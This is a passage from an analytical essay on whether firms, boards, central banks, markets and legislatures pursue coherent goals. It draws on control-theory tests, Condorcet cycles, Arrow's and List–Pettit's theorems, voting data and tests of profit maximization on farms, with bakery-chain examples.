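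How they explain the awkward results matters more for whether the model can be proved wrong. They first rule out faulty questions as the reason for the System 3 result, because they had derived the questions carefully from the theory. They then suggest that the questions missed new forms of central management, such as teams and virtual structures, and conclude that the data corroborate the model. They also consider companies that behave immorally and still prosper, and reply that the consequences will tend to destroy that success sooner or later. They set no time limit, so no observation could contradict this claim.

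In one of their counts, managers at 212 of 353 organizations rated none of the five functions above 3 on a five-point scale. If all five are necessary, organizations must be able to keep going with weak functions, and the survey gives no threshold below which a function is too weak.

According to Schwaninger and Scheef, two earlier dissertations came closer to a real test. Cristina Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups in 2006 and found that System 4 had a significant positive influence on viability, but her other results were ambiguous and the founders had trouble telling Systems 3, 4 and 5 apart. In 2005 Frost studied groups of specialists sharing expertise within Siemens. He measured survival directly, and found a strong correlation between the functions and how long the groups lasted. A study could extend this to whole companies by scoring them now, publishing the scores, and checking in ten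 years whether the scores predict closures better than size and cash reserves do.

So the VSM can fail a test if the tester fixes the measures in advance, but its supporters have mostly used it to diagnose organizations. The model also assumes only one candidate goal, survival as a separate organization. The family that owns the bakery chain hopes to sell it. If a supermarket buys the chain and absorbs it, the family will have achieved its goal, but the chain will no longer be a viable system.

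### Finding the controlled variable

Powers proposed a way to find out what a system controls without asking it or looking inside. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes the procedure:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable changes by the full amount, the guess was wrong.
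4. If it hardly changes, try other disturbances until one succeeds or the guess is hard to doubt.

Marken's example is a beaver that may be building its dam to silence the sound of running water. To test this, an experimenter could play the sound through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, it may be controlling the noise. Marken says nobody has run this test systematically, although observations of beavers suggest it might work.

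The test can separate goals that usually coincide. A bakery that always has about fifty loaves on display may be controlling the number of loaves or keeping the shelf looking full. If head office installs a shelf twice as long and the bakery still displays fifty loaves, it is controlling the number. But the tester also has to see that the system's own actions keep the variable steady. The town's population hardly changes when the bakery raises its prices, but the bakery isn't responsible for that.

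Researchers can rarely disturb a whole institution on purpose, so they usually have to wait for a strike, a drought or a war. Then they have only records to work with, and records of a good controller's behavior are misleading.

### Friedman's thermostat

The problem is named after the economist Milton Friedman. In a blog post quoted by The American Prospect, the economist Nick Rowe explains it with a car on a hilly road. A skilled driver presses the accelerator harder uphill and eases off downhill, so the speed stays constant. A passenger who knew nothing about cars would see the pedal and the road go up and down while the speed stayed the same, and might conclude that neither affects speed.

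The better a system controls a variable, the less evidence of that control appears in the statistics. *The Psychologist* predicts the same pattern in people. Someone who holds a perception steady will show no reliable relationship between that perception and their actions. *Monetary Policy Analysis Is Hard* (2017) uses the argument to explain why measured inflation expectations do not help forecast changes in American inflation. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may have stabilized those expectations.

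Rowe adds that including the hills in the analysis doesn't help, because the pedal and the hills move together exactly, and that watching a clumsy driver doesn't help either. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) disputes this with the example of a house whose owner sets the heating each morning to offset the outdoor temperature, but makes small random mistakes. The heating can therefore differ slightly between two equally cold days, and the house is slightly warmer on the day with more heating. With enough such days, an ordinary regression on both the heating and the weather gives the correct effect of each.

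The two arguments concern different kinds of mistake. If a driver presses the pedal exactly 10% too little on every hill, the pedal still moves in step with the hills and the passenger learns nothing. A mistake helps the passenger if it is unrelated to anything else that affects the speed. A central bank seldom makes such mistakes, because its staff study nearly everything that might affect inflation, including things the statistician can't see. *Nick Rowe on interest rates and inflation* quotes Rowe as calling inflation targeting close to the worst possible experimental design.

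Rowe's post also describes a more informative case, in which the driver holds the pedal to the floor on a very steep hill and the car still slows down. This is good evidence that the driver wants to go faster and that the pedal is at its limit. For a central bank, too, the informative periods are those when control is under strain.

### Central banks and inflation

A central bank with an inflation target is the institution that most resembles a thermostat. It has a reference value (often 2%), a published measure of inflation, and an instrument, the short-term interest rate. Under a design rule called the Taylor principle, the bank must raise its rate by more than one percentage point when inflation rises by one. If it raised the rate by only half a point, borrowing would become cheaper after allowing for inflation, so people would spend more and widen the gap between inflation and its target.

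Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, judged that the Fed had acquired a thermostat around 1985. Before then, inflation varied like the temperature of an unheated room in a changeable climate. Afterwards it was low and fairly steady, despite a large disturbance to the economy. Velocity, the rate at which money changes hands, climbed to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. Friedman reports that the Fed kept money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and allowed 7.5% a year during the fall.

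That appears to pass Powers's test, but the result has other possible explanations. Velocity is total spending divided by the quantity of money, so if spending grows steadily for any reason, slow money growth will show up as rising velocity. Inflation also became steadier in many countries at about the same time, and smaller disturbances might be part of the reason. Friedman noticed that banks with an explicit inflation target did about as well as those without one, which suggests that the announced goal mattered less than the one the banks acted on.

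In the 2010s the error went the other way. Whelan (2021) describes how central banks' inability to reach their targets raised doubts about how far they can control inflation. Interest rates were already close to zero in many rich countries, which left little room to cut them, as with Rowe's steep hill or Econlib's example of a furnace too small for a severe cold front. Central banks turned to other instruments, such as large-scale bond buying, as one would expect if they were trying to hit their targets and could no longer rely on rate cuts. *How do central banks control inflation?* (Castillo-Martinez and Reis, 2024) lists several instruments besides the interest rate and argues that fiscal support is also essential, which would make the controller the central bank and the treasury together.

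The inflation surge of 2021–23 was a harder test, because the Fed was free to move its main instrument, the interest rate. American consumer prices rose by 1.4% in the year to January 2021 and by 7.9% in the year to February 2022, but for over a year the Fed kept its rate near zero and did not use it to cancel the disturbance. It then raised the rate by 5.25 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, and inflation fell from a peak of 9.1% to about 3%.

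The Fed's officials had expected the surge to pass by itself, so the delay can count as predictive feedback with a bad prediction. A central bank has to predict because its decisions take a long time to work. Friedman put the lag between money and prices at about two years, and a bank that reacted fully to every month's figure would be like the heating that adds 90 degrees. But the Fed didn't cause all of the fall in inflation, since energy prices dropped and supply bottlenecks cleared in the same months. To apply Powers's test, we would need a model of the economy to estimate what inflation would have been without the rate rises. Hetzel (2023), in *What Is the Monetary Standard?*, complains that the Fed doesn't explain which structure of the economy it relies on.

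Even the direction of the effect is in dispute. *Neo Fisherism Look It Works* (2018) defends the view that higher interest rates eventually raise inflation, which would turn the Taylor principle into positive feedback. Turkey came close to testing this. President Erdoğan also maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, and the central bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021 while prices were already rising fast. Official inflation passed 85% a year later. The lira collapsed over the same period and much else differed from the United States, so this one case can't measure the effect of the rate cuts. But after the same worldwide disturbance, the error grew far larger in Turkey, where the central bank cut its rate when the Taylor principle required raising it.

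The years since then suggest that inflation isn't the only thing the Fed controls. It began cutting its rate in September 2024, when inflation was still above the 2% target and unemployment had risen slightly. By the start of 2026, inflation had been above the target for almost five years. In the euro area, where the central bank's mandate puts price stability first, inflation peaked at 10.6% in October 2022 and was close to 2% for most of 2025.

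A tester who assumed that the Fed's only goal was 2% inflation would conclude that it had a low gain, meaning that it responds weakly to deviations from its target. But its legal mandate also includes employment, and the rate cuts make more sense if it is trying to stabilize both. Ashby's law explains why it can't do so perfectly. A slump in demand lowers both inflation and employment, so a lower interest rate helps with both. But a jump in oil prices raises inflation and lowers employment, and no single interest rate can offset both effects.

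### Targets that move, and goals without a target

Most firms have no official reference value. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people and organizations can't compare every option, so they *satisfice*, or search until they find one that is good enough. Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the firm on this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Their firm has separate targets for things like sales, stocks and profit, and attends to them one at a time. Missing a target triggers a search for a remedy, which begins close to the problem and to what the firm already does. While the firm is meeting its targets, it lets spare resources build up.

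The targets also move with experience. Suppose a company aims for £1 million of profit, earns £700,000 every year, and lowers its target each year by a quarter of the shortfall. After five years the target is about £771,000. An observer who assumed a fixed target would mistake this adjustment for a loss of interest in profit.

Satisficing corrects only shortfalls from a target, whereas thermostatic control corrects deviations in either direction, and both differ from maximizing. The table shows how three firms would respond to a flat annual levy and to an annual gift of the same size. It assumes that each firm started exactly at its target or maximum, and that neither the levy nor the gift affects what another loaf costs or earns.

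| The firm | Levy of £200,000 | Gift of £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds profit at a fixed level | Finds £200,000 elsewhere | Gives up £200,000, perhaps in higher wages |
| Satisfices | Searches for savings until profit is acceptable | Stops searching and lets costs drift up |
| Maximizes profit | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

A firm that maximizes profit doesn't change its plan when it receives or pays a fixed sum, because the plan that was most profitable before still is. If a company finds large savings only after a bad year, it probably wasn't maximizing profit before.

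Powers's analysis of laboratory rats shows how sharply controlling a quantity can differ from maximizing it. A rat that gets one pellet for every *n* presses of a lever presses faster as *n* rises, much as if it were keeping its rate of food constant. If the experimenter adds free pellets, the rat presses less, and it stops once the free food reaches that rate. An animal that wanted as much food as possible would take the free pellets and keep pressing.

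Control theory also doesn't explain where a reference value comes from. Powers holds that living things set their own, whereas an artificial controller's user sets it from outside. The Bank of England resembles an artificial controller in this respect, because the Treasury sets its 2% target. The Bank may pursue the target competently, but to explain why it is 2% and not 4%, we would have to look at the government.

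A goal such as "as much profit as possible" has no reference value. If a tester imposed the £200,000 levy on a perfect profit maximizer, the firm would do nothing to offset it and profit would fall by the full £200,000. By Powers's test, profit would not be a controlled variable. To test for maximization, economists therefore need to compare what a firm did with what it could have done.

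## The view that groups lack coherent goals: aggregation paradoxes and their remedies

A firm can maximize something only if there is a consistent ranking of its options. The tests so far have taken that ranking from the candidate goal. But a board or a parliament decides by combining the views of several people, and the combination can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. Some sceptics conclude that a group's "goal" is only whatever its voting procedure happened to produce.

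### A board that votes in a circle

Suppose the bakery chain can afford one new shop and has three possible sites. Three directors rank them.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Station | Market square | Hospital |
| Head baker | Market square | Hospital | Station |
| Family's representative | Hospital | Station | Market square |

The station beats the market square by two votes to one, since only the head baker disagrees. The market square beats the hospital by the same margin, and so does the hospital against the station. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No utility function fits the board's preferences, because it would have to assign the station a higher number than the market square, the market square a higher number than the hospital, and the hospital a higher number than the station.

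An estate agent could make money from this cycle. Suppose the chain already holds the station site, and each majority would pay £1,000 to move to the site it prefers. The agent swaps the station for the hospital, the hospital for the market square, and the market square for the station, charging £1,000 each time. A majority of the board approves every swap, but the chain ends up with the station site again and £3,000 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It is the main reason for treating coherence as a test, because a system that spends resources to return to where it started is wasting them, whatever its goal.

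Directors who know what the agent is planning can avoid going through all three swaps. They can see that they would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave them with the station and a bill for £3,000. A majority would rather have the hospital for £1,000, so the board stops after one swap.

But *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version that works even against people with foresight. In the bakery's case, the agent first asks for £1,000 to go away. If the board refuses, the agent will offer the market square in exchange for the station, and if the board refuses again, the hospital. The directors reason backward. They would accept the hospital at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between the market square and the hospital, and they would take the market square. The first step is therefore a choice between the market square and paying £1,000 to keep the station.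 A majority prefers the station even at that price, so the chain pays to keep a site it already had.

A company can defend itself with a simple rule against reopening settled questions, but the result then depends on the order of the votes, so whoever writes the agenda chooses the site. Suppose the board compares two sites and puts the winner against the third. If it begins with the station and the market square, the hospital wins. If it begins with the market square and the hospital, the station wins, and if it begins with the hospital and the station, the market square wins.

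### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, and Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
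- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the bakery's board shows. Other procedures, such as the Borda count, fail the last one. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B gets 140 points for every 100 voters and A gets 120, so B wins, but A would win if C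 dropped out.

The first condition is often the easiest to give up. If the three sites lay along one road, and every director had a favourite spot and liked sites less the further they were from it, majority voting could not produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that such "single-peaked" preferences are enough to prevent cycles.

Whether a group needs a ranking at all is disputed. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was demanding a property of individual choice from collective choice. Arrow answered in his second edition that without a consistent ranking, a group's choice would depend on the path it took to reach that choice, as happens with the bakery's board.

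A group can escape the money pump without a full ranking. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study rules that meet a weaker requirement, under which no cycle may contain a strict preference. A board would meet this requirement if it counted one site as better than another only when every director agreed. But our three directors don't all agree on how to rank any pair of sites, so under this rule the board would have no view about where to open the shop.

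### Contradictory judgments

Boards also vote on questions of fact and law, and their majority votes on these questions can also contradict one another. Suppose the directors agree that they should buy a rival if and only if the purchase is both lawful and affordable.

| Director | Lawful? | Affordable? | Proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | No | No |
| Head baker | No | Yes | No |
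| Family's representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but majorities hold that the purchase is lawful, that it is affordable, and that the company shouldn't proceed. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Philosophers now call it the *discursive dilemma*, because a group has to choose between following the majority on every question and being consistent.

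*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It considers procedures that meet three conditions. *Universal domain* means the procedure works for any combination of consistent individual views. *Anonymity* means it doesn't matter who holds which view. *Systematicity* means the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. No such procedure can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

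The example of the bakery's board proves this for three people. Two members support each of three claims: that the purchase is lawful, that it is affordable, and that it is not both. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat all three claims alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept the opposite of the third claim, that the purchase is both lawful and affordable, which contradicts its rejection of the first.

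Mongin reports in *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) that other theorems soon superseded this one. Some replace anonymity with the weaker condition that nobody is a dictator, so spreading power unequally among several people doesn't by itself solve the problem. List and Pettit explain in *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* that their theorem and Arrow's are related, but neither follows trivially from the other.

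Groups do reach consistent decisions, and List and Pettit describe what groups give up to do so. The table applies their account to the board.

| Remedy | What the board does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises only | Finds the purchase lawful and affordable, so proceeds | Systematicity |
| Let the head of a hierarchy decide | Adopts that person's views on all three questions | Anonymity |
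| Let a chair step in when the votes conflict | Follows the majority unless it is inconsistent, then follows the chair | Anonymity and systematicity |
| Talk until views line up | Votes only once members no longer disagree in this pattern | Universal domain |
| Require a large majority | Reaches no view on any of the questions | Completeness |

Premise-based voting is popular because it lets a group give reasons for what it does, but it can lead the group to a decision that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and so opposes the sacrifice, but each claim has majority support. If they vote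 on the premises, the company will buy the guard even though none of its owners thinks it should.

The members may also disagree about which questions are the premises. A director who is sure the purchase would be a mistake could start from that and infer that the purchase must be either unlawful or unaffordable.

Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority might vote against cutting spending elsewhere, without anyone noticing that the three decisions are inconsistent.

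### How often groups are incoherent

The theorems show that incoherence is possible under certain procedures, but not that it is common. Estimates of its frequency usually start by assuming that voters choose their rankings at random. With three voters and three options, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. With very many voters, the figure rises to 8.8%. If there are also ten options, then 49% of the time no option beats all the others.

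Real voters don't choose their rankings at random. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries that asked people to rate the parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates they examined had cycles, or 0.06%.

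Their explanation is that most people rank parties largely by how close they are on a left–right scale, so few people put the middle party last, which is roughly Black's condition. This pattern protects even close elections from cycles. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Both leads were narrow, but only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that would work against both at once, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third.

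Earlier reviews were more cautious. *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006) concludes that cycles do not seem widespread but have clearly occurred in actual elections, and *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) considers the matter unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella's study is much larger than those available to the earlier reviews, and it makes a strong case that cycles are rare in national elections. It doesn't cover legislatures, which vote on bills and amendments that may not fit on a single scale.

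The political scientist William Riker thought that cycles in legislatures were common and important. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that they make the "will of the people" meaningless and let clever politicians win by controlling the agenda. One of his examples was a 1956 bill to give American states federal money for building schools. The House of Representatives adopted an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools, then defeated the amended bill. Riker inferred that the House would have passed the original bill. If so, its preferences formed a cycle, because it preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended bill, and the original to no bill.

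Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence for the cycles was mistaken or missing. In the schools case, the House never held a vote between the original bill and no bill. Mackie argued that it would probably have rejected that bill too, in which case the majority's first choice was to do nothing. The Brexit votes of 2019 also lack a direct comparison needed to establish a cycle.

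Mackie's criticism seems right about the individual cases, because Riker had to guess the preferences his conclusions depended on. But it doesn't show that cycles are rare in every kind of legislative business. They are unavoidable when three selfish members divide a sum of money by majority vote. A proposal to give them £1.5 million, £1.5 million and nothing loses to one that gives them nothing, £2 million and £1 million, because the second and third members both get more. That proposal loses to £1 million, nothing and £2 million, which the first and third prefer, and the first and second then prefer the original proposal. Researchers have also reported likely cycles in matters before the Dutch parliament in 1995 and 1996. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures avoid such instability mainly through their rules, which let a committee decide what comes to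 a vote and limit who can amend it.

Courts leave better records than legislatures, because judges write down their reasons. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered whether a convicted murderer should get a new trial. Five justices held that his confession had been coerced, and a different five held that using it had not been harmless. Together those findings required a new trial, but only four justices would have ordered one based on their own views. Justice Kennedy thought the confession had not been coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding on that point and supplied the fifth vote for a new trial, so the court in effect decided the case by voting on the premises.

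In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the same court followed its members' conclusions. By five votes to four, it upheld a law that let citizens of Washington, D.C., bring certain lawsuits in federal courts. Three of the five justices relied on one constitutional argument and two on another, though a majority of the court rejected each argument. Scholars picked out both cases because they were odd, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often the dilemma arises. But they show that a court can switch between remedies, which makes its decisions hard to predict even for someone who knows every justice's views.

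Experiments that compare groups with individuals have mostly tested how they handle risk. John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling reported in 1999 that groups were no more consistent than individuals with expected utility theory. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2007) studied a simpler mistake and found that groups chose a gamble when a plainly better one was available less often than individuals did, and larger groups less often than smaller ones. Neither result suggests that groups are less rational than the people in them. The groups could talk before choosing, so the results are more relevant to a board meeting than to an election.

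### Which market behaviour adds up

Market demand generally doesn't match the choices of a single rational consumer, even if every real consumer is perfectly rational. Economists nevertheless often describe demand as if one "representative" consumer did all the buying. If that description were accurate, we could attribute that consumer's goal to the market.

Suppose two people each have £12 a week for bread and cheese. One always buys six loaves and spends the rest on cheese, while the other always buys six cheeses and spends the rest on bread.

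| | Bread £2, cheese £1 | Bread £1, cheese £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread lover | 6 loaves, 0 cheeses | 6 loaves, 3 cheeses |
| Cheese lover | 3 loaves, 6 cheeses | 0 loaves, 6 cheeses |
| Together | 9 loaves, 6 cheeses | 6 loaves, 9 cheeses |

Together, the shoppers buy more of whichever food is more expensive. If a single shopper with £24 made the same choices, no utility function could produce them. In the first week, that shopper would spend £24 on nine loaves and six cheeses when six loaves and nine cheeses cost £21. In the second week, the shopper would spend £24 on six loaves and nine cheeses when nine loaves and six cheeses cost £21. Each basket would have to be better than the other, which is impossible. Yet a simple utility function explains each real shopper's choices.

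In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied economies where people's incomes come from selling what they own, so that a change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer. They showed that the combined demand must vary continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and obey the accounting rule that people's purchases cost as much as their sales bring in. Beyond that, it can take almost any form as long as no price gets too close to zero. Supply may therefore equal demand at several sets of prices, and nothing guarantees that the market will move toward any of them.

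Under standard assumptions, each equilibrium of a competitive market still maximizes some weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. But the weights depend on how much each person can spend, so they change whenever prices do. A goal that changes with the behaviour it is supposed to explain doesn't help predict that behaviour. The laboratory markets of random traders avoided this problem because the experimenter had fixed the money value of each unit to each trader, so there was a single total gain to measure.

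Like Arrow's theorem, the result shows only what is possible. The economist Werner Hildenbrand argued in the 1990s that total demand for a good will usually fall when its price rises if spending patterns vary more among richer households than among poorer ones. He found this difference in variation in British and French household surveys. Total demand is then better behaved, but it still may not match the demand of any single agent.

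The production side of a market is different. Suppose two flour mills take the prices of flour and wheat as given, and each chooses the output that earns it the most profit. Neither mill's choice limits the other's, and both profits are in the same currency. The largest possible total profit is therefore the sum of the largest profit each mill can make, and the mills reach it without coordinating. Consumers also maximize, but what they maximize has no common unit, so it can't be added up.

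*Testing Profit Maximization in the U.S. Cement Industry* (Chambers and Rehbeck, 2024) uses this fact to test an industry from its total inputs and outputs. If the same firms are present throughout and each maximizes profit at the going prices, the industry as a whole satisfies the weak axiom of profit maximization. When firms enter and leave, the test must account for which firms were present each year.

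The argument fails if firms are large enough to affect prices. Suppose two mills produce flour at no cost, and the price per tonne in pounds is 12 minus the total number of tonnes they produce. If each mill expects the other to produce 4 tonnes, its own best output is also 4. The price is then £4 and together they earn £32. If they produced 3 tonnes each, the price would be £6 and they would earn £36. Each mill maximizes its own profit, but they don't maximize their combined profit unless they form a cartel. So we can treat an industry as one profit-seeker if its firms are too small to affect prices or if they collude completely, but not in the cases between.

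### Does an incoherent group have no goal?

If a group's choices don't fit any utility function, it can't be a perfect maximizer, but it may still have a goal. We wouldn't conclude that a person had no goals on the same evidence. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The preferences of 17 students formed a cycle, yet we would still say they cared whom they married. May had designed the choices to bring cycles out, so we can't compare his rate directly with Barbaro and Kurella's.

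A person's preferences can form a cycle in the same way as a board's. If a sole owner compared the bakery's three sites by rent, passing trade and size, and always preferred the site that was better on two of the three, those criteria could replace the directors in the table. *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice* argues that even reflective people can have good reasons for following rules that produce cycles. It lists ethical rules for choosing on behalf of a group, and practical rules for choosing between things with several attributes.

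A cycle also usually covers only some of the options. Suppose the bakery had looked at twenty sites, and all three directors thought that seventeen were worse than the station, the market square and the hospital. An observer who knew this could predict that the new shop would open at one of those three, whatever the order of the votes. If all twenty sites were equally likely beforehand, the board's optimization power is at least log₂(20/3) ≈ 2.7 bits out of a possible 4.3. The cycle makes the board's choice harder to predict exactly, but most of the predictive gain remains.

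A cycle in a group's preferences is stronger evidence that the group lacks a goal when the cycle includes nearly every option, as when selfish members divide a budget. The members' preferences then rule out very little, and the result depends on the agenda. If one person controls the agenda, we should test that person's goal as a candidate for the group's goal. If nobody does, the sceptics are probably right that the group has no goal in that area.

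Coherence isn't enough for goal-directedness either, because an electorate can have a coherent ranking that the state doesn't act on. Barbaro and Kurella found that in parliamentary elections under proportional representation, the party that would beat every other party head to head became the largest party only 61% of the time. According to their data, Vicente Fox won the most votes in Mexico's 2000 presidential election although he would have lost head to head to each of the other candidates in the survey.

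Firms can form coherent goals more easily than markets or states. Shareholders who care only about their return, and agree about which plans will earn the most, rank the plans identically, so their preferences can't produce a cycle. The law professor Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that this is one reason why investors own most large companies. Workers tend to own firms where they all do similar jobs, as in many law partnerships, because owners with conflicting interests find it hard to make decisions together. Companies also give up anonymity more readily than parliaments do. List and Pettit observe that many corporate bodies implicitly rely on their directors to keep the body consistent, whatever the members think, though the shareholders may revolt.

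If the bakery's chair settles every conflict, the coherent goal may belong only to the chair and not to the bakery, as with Pettit's dictatorial spokesperson. To find out, we would have to see whether the same goal still predicted the bakery's decisions under the next chair.

Legislatures have many members with equal votes, a changing list of questions and no common unit such as money. Shepsle called Congress "a 'they,' not an 'it'" in the title of a 1992 article, and argued that it makes little sense to ask what Congress as a whole intended by a law. Strong parties make a legislature more coherent, because members who follow their leaders vote in fewer patterns. A parliament in which one disciplined party has a majority can be about as coherent as that party's leadership, but the House of Commons of 2019 had no such majority.

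A state whose executive can act alone looks more like a firm. A president who decides whether to join a treaty needs only a consistent ranking of their own, so we should expect fewer contradictions in foreign policy than in a budget that needs the votes of hundreds of legislators. The contradictions may instead appear when a new president takes office. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. If we assume a single fixed goal, these reversals look like wasted effort. A model that allows goals to switch, like Orseau and colleagues', removes the inconsistency, but the goals then belong to administrations rather than to the country.

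## Do firms choose as profit maximizers would? Tests on prices and quantities

A firm's owners can compare options in money, so it is easier for a firm than for a parliament to rank its options consistently. The firm may still not act on the ranking. To check directly, we would need to know every plan the firm could have followed and what each would have earned, which usually nobody knows, even inside the firm. Economists instead use the firm's own record. If a bakery made 14 loaves from 18 kilos of flour last year, it could presumably do the same this year, so we can work out whether that would have earned more than what it actually did.

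### Comparing a firm with itself

Suppose the bakery sells bread for £2 a loaf in each of two years, and flour is its only cost. In year 1 flour costs £1 a kilo, and the bakery makes 10 loaves from 12 kilos. In year 2 flour costs £1.50 a kilo, and the bakery makes 14 loaves from 18 kilos. The table shows the profit from each plan at each year's prices.

| | 10 loaves from 12 kilos | 14 loaves from 18 kilos | What the bakery did |
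|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, flour at £1 | £8 | £10 | 10 loaves |
| Year 2, flour at £1.50 | £2 | £1 | 14 loaves |

In each year, the bakery would have earned more from the plan it used in the other year. The larger plan makes 4 more loaves, worth £8, from 6 more kilos of flour. In year 1 the bakery used the smaller plan, though the extra flour would have cost only £6 and the larger plan would have earned £2 more. It used the larger plan in year 2, when the extra flour cost £9, and so earned £1 less than it would have with the smaller plan.

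A firm satisfies the weak axiom of profit maximization (WAPM) if this never happens. Let *y*ₜ be the firm's plan in year *t*, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, and let *p*ₜ be that year's prices, so that *p*ₜ · *y*ₜ is its profit. The axiom says that

*p*ₜ · *y*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ · *y*ₛ for every pair of years *t* and *s*.

*Stochastic Production and the Law of Supply* (Dasgupta 1999) traces the history of this condition. Paul Samuelson showed in 1947 that any firm that maximizes profit at given prices must meet it. In 1972 Giora Hanoch and Michael Rothschild pointed out that the condition is also sufficient, meaning that if a firm passes, we can always construct a technology under which each of its plans was the most profitable one available. Sydney Afriat developed the same approach in another paper that year, and Hal Varian named the condition in 1984.

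The test therefore needs no formula for how flour becomes bread. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, contrasts it with the usual procedure, in which the economist picks a formula, estimates its parameters from the data, and checks whether they have the values that maximization implies. If they don't, the fault may lie with the formula and not the firm. Varian also thinks that exact maximization is a dull hypothesis. Firms are very unlikely to maximize exactly, and with enough data a statistical test will detect even a trivial lapse. He would rather know how much the lapse cost. His residual for a violation is the extra profit the firm could have made, as a share of the profit it did make:

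(*p*ₜ · *y*ₛ)/(*p*ₜ · *y*ₜ) − 1.

For the bakery this is 10/8 − 1 = 25% in year 1 and 2/1 − 1 = 100% in year 2. In a footnote, Varian suggests 5% as a reasonable limit for calling a firm more or less a maximizer, though he says the right limit depends on the problem.

The 100% in year 2 amounts to only £1, because the bakery made only £1 that year. Tauer and Stefanides (1997), in *Success in Maximizing Profits and Reasons for Profit Deviation on Dairy Farms*, divide by receipts instead, since a firm's profit can be close to zero or negative. On their measure, the profit the bakery gave up was 10% of its receipts in year 1 and 3.6% in year 2, so year 2 now looks better than year 1 rather than worse.

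An easier test, the weak axiom of cost minimization, checks only whether the firm produced its output as cheaply as it could. It compares the firm's costs in one year with the cost, at the same prices, of any other plan that produced at least as much. Every profit maximizer must pass, but a firm can also pass while making far too much or too little bread to maximize profit. The bakery passes because the larger plan would have cost £18 instead of £12 in year 1, and the smaller plan would have made too few loaves to be included in the comparison in year 2.

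### Why farms violate half of the comparisons

Much of the evidence comes from farms, because farm associations and universities collect accounts from the same farms every year. *Farm-level nonparametric analysis of cost-minimization and profit-maximization behavior* (Featherstone, Moghnieh and Goodwin, 1995) tested 289 Kansas farms from 1973 to 1990. Comparing each of the 18 years with the other 17 gives 306 comparisons per farm. The average farm violated the WAPM in 158.6 of them, and no farm had fewer than 150 violations. The mean forgone profit was 40%. Even the most successful farm had an average forgone profit of 10.8%, more than twice Varian's limit.

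A farm that made no mistakes could have a similar number of violations. Suppose its methods improve steadily while prices change too little to matter. At any year's prices, every later plan would then have earned more than the plan the farm chose that year, so the farm would violate all 153 comparisons with a later year and none of the 153 with an earlier one. These violations wouldn't be mistakes, because the farm couldn't have used the later methods earlier. The seeds of 1985, for example, weren't available in 1979. Varian therefore recommends looking at the pattern of violations, and suspects technical progress or learning by doing when most of them involve later years.

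Featherstone and colleagues therefore reran the test, comparing each year only with earlier ones. The average farm still failed 61.9 of 153 comparisons, and the mean forgone profit was 25.6%. No farm came within 5% of maximum profit, but 13 came within 10%.

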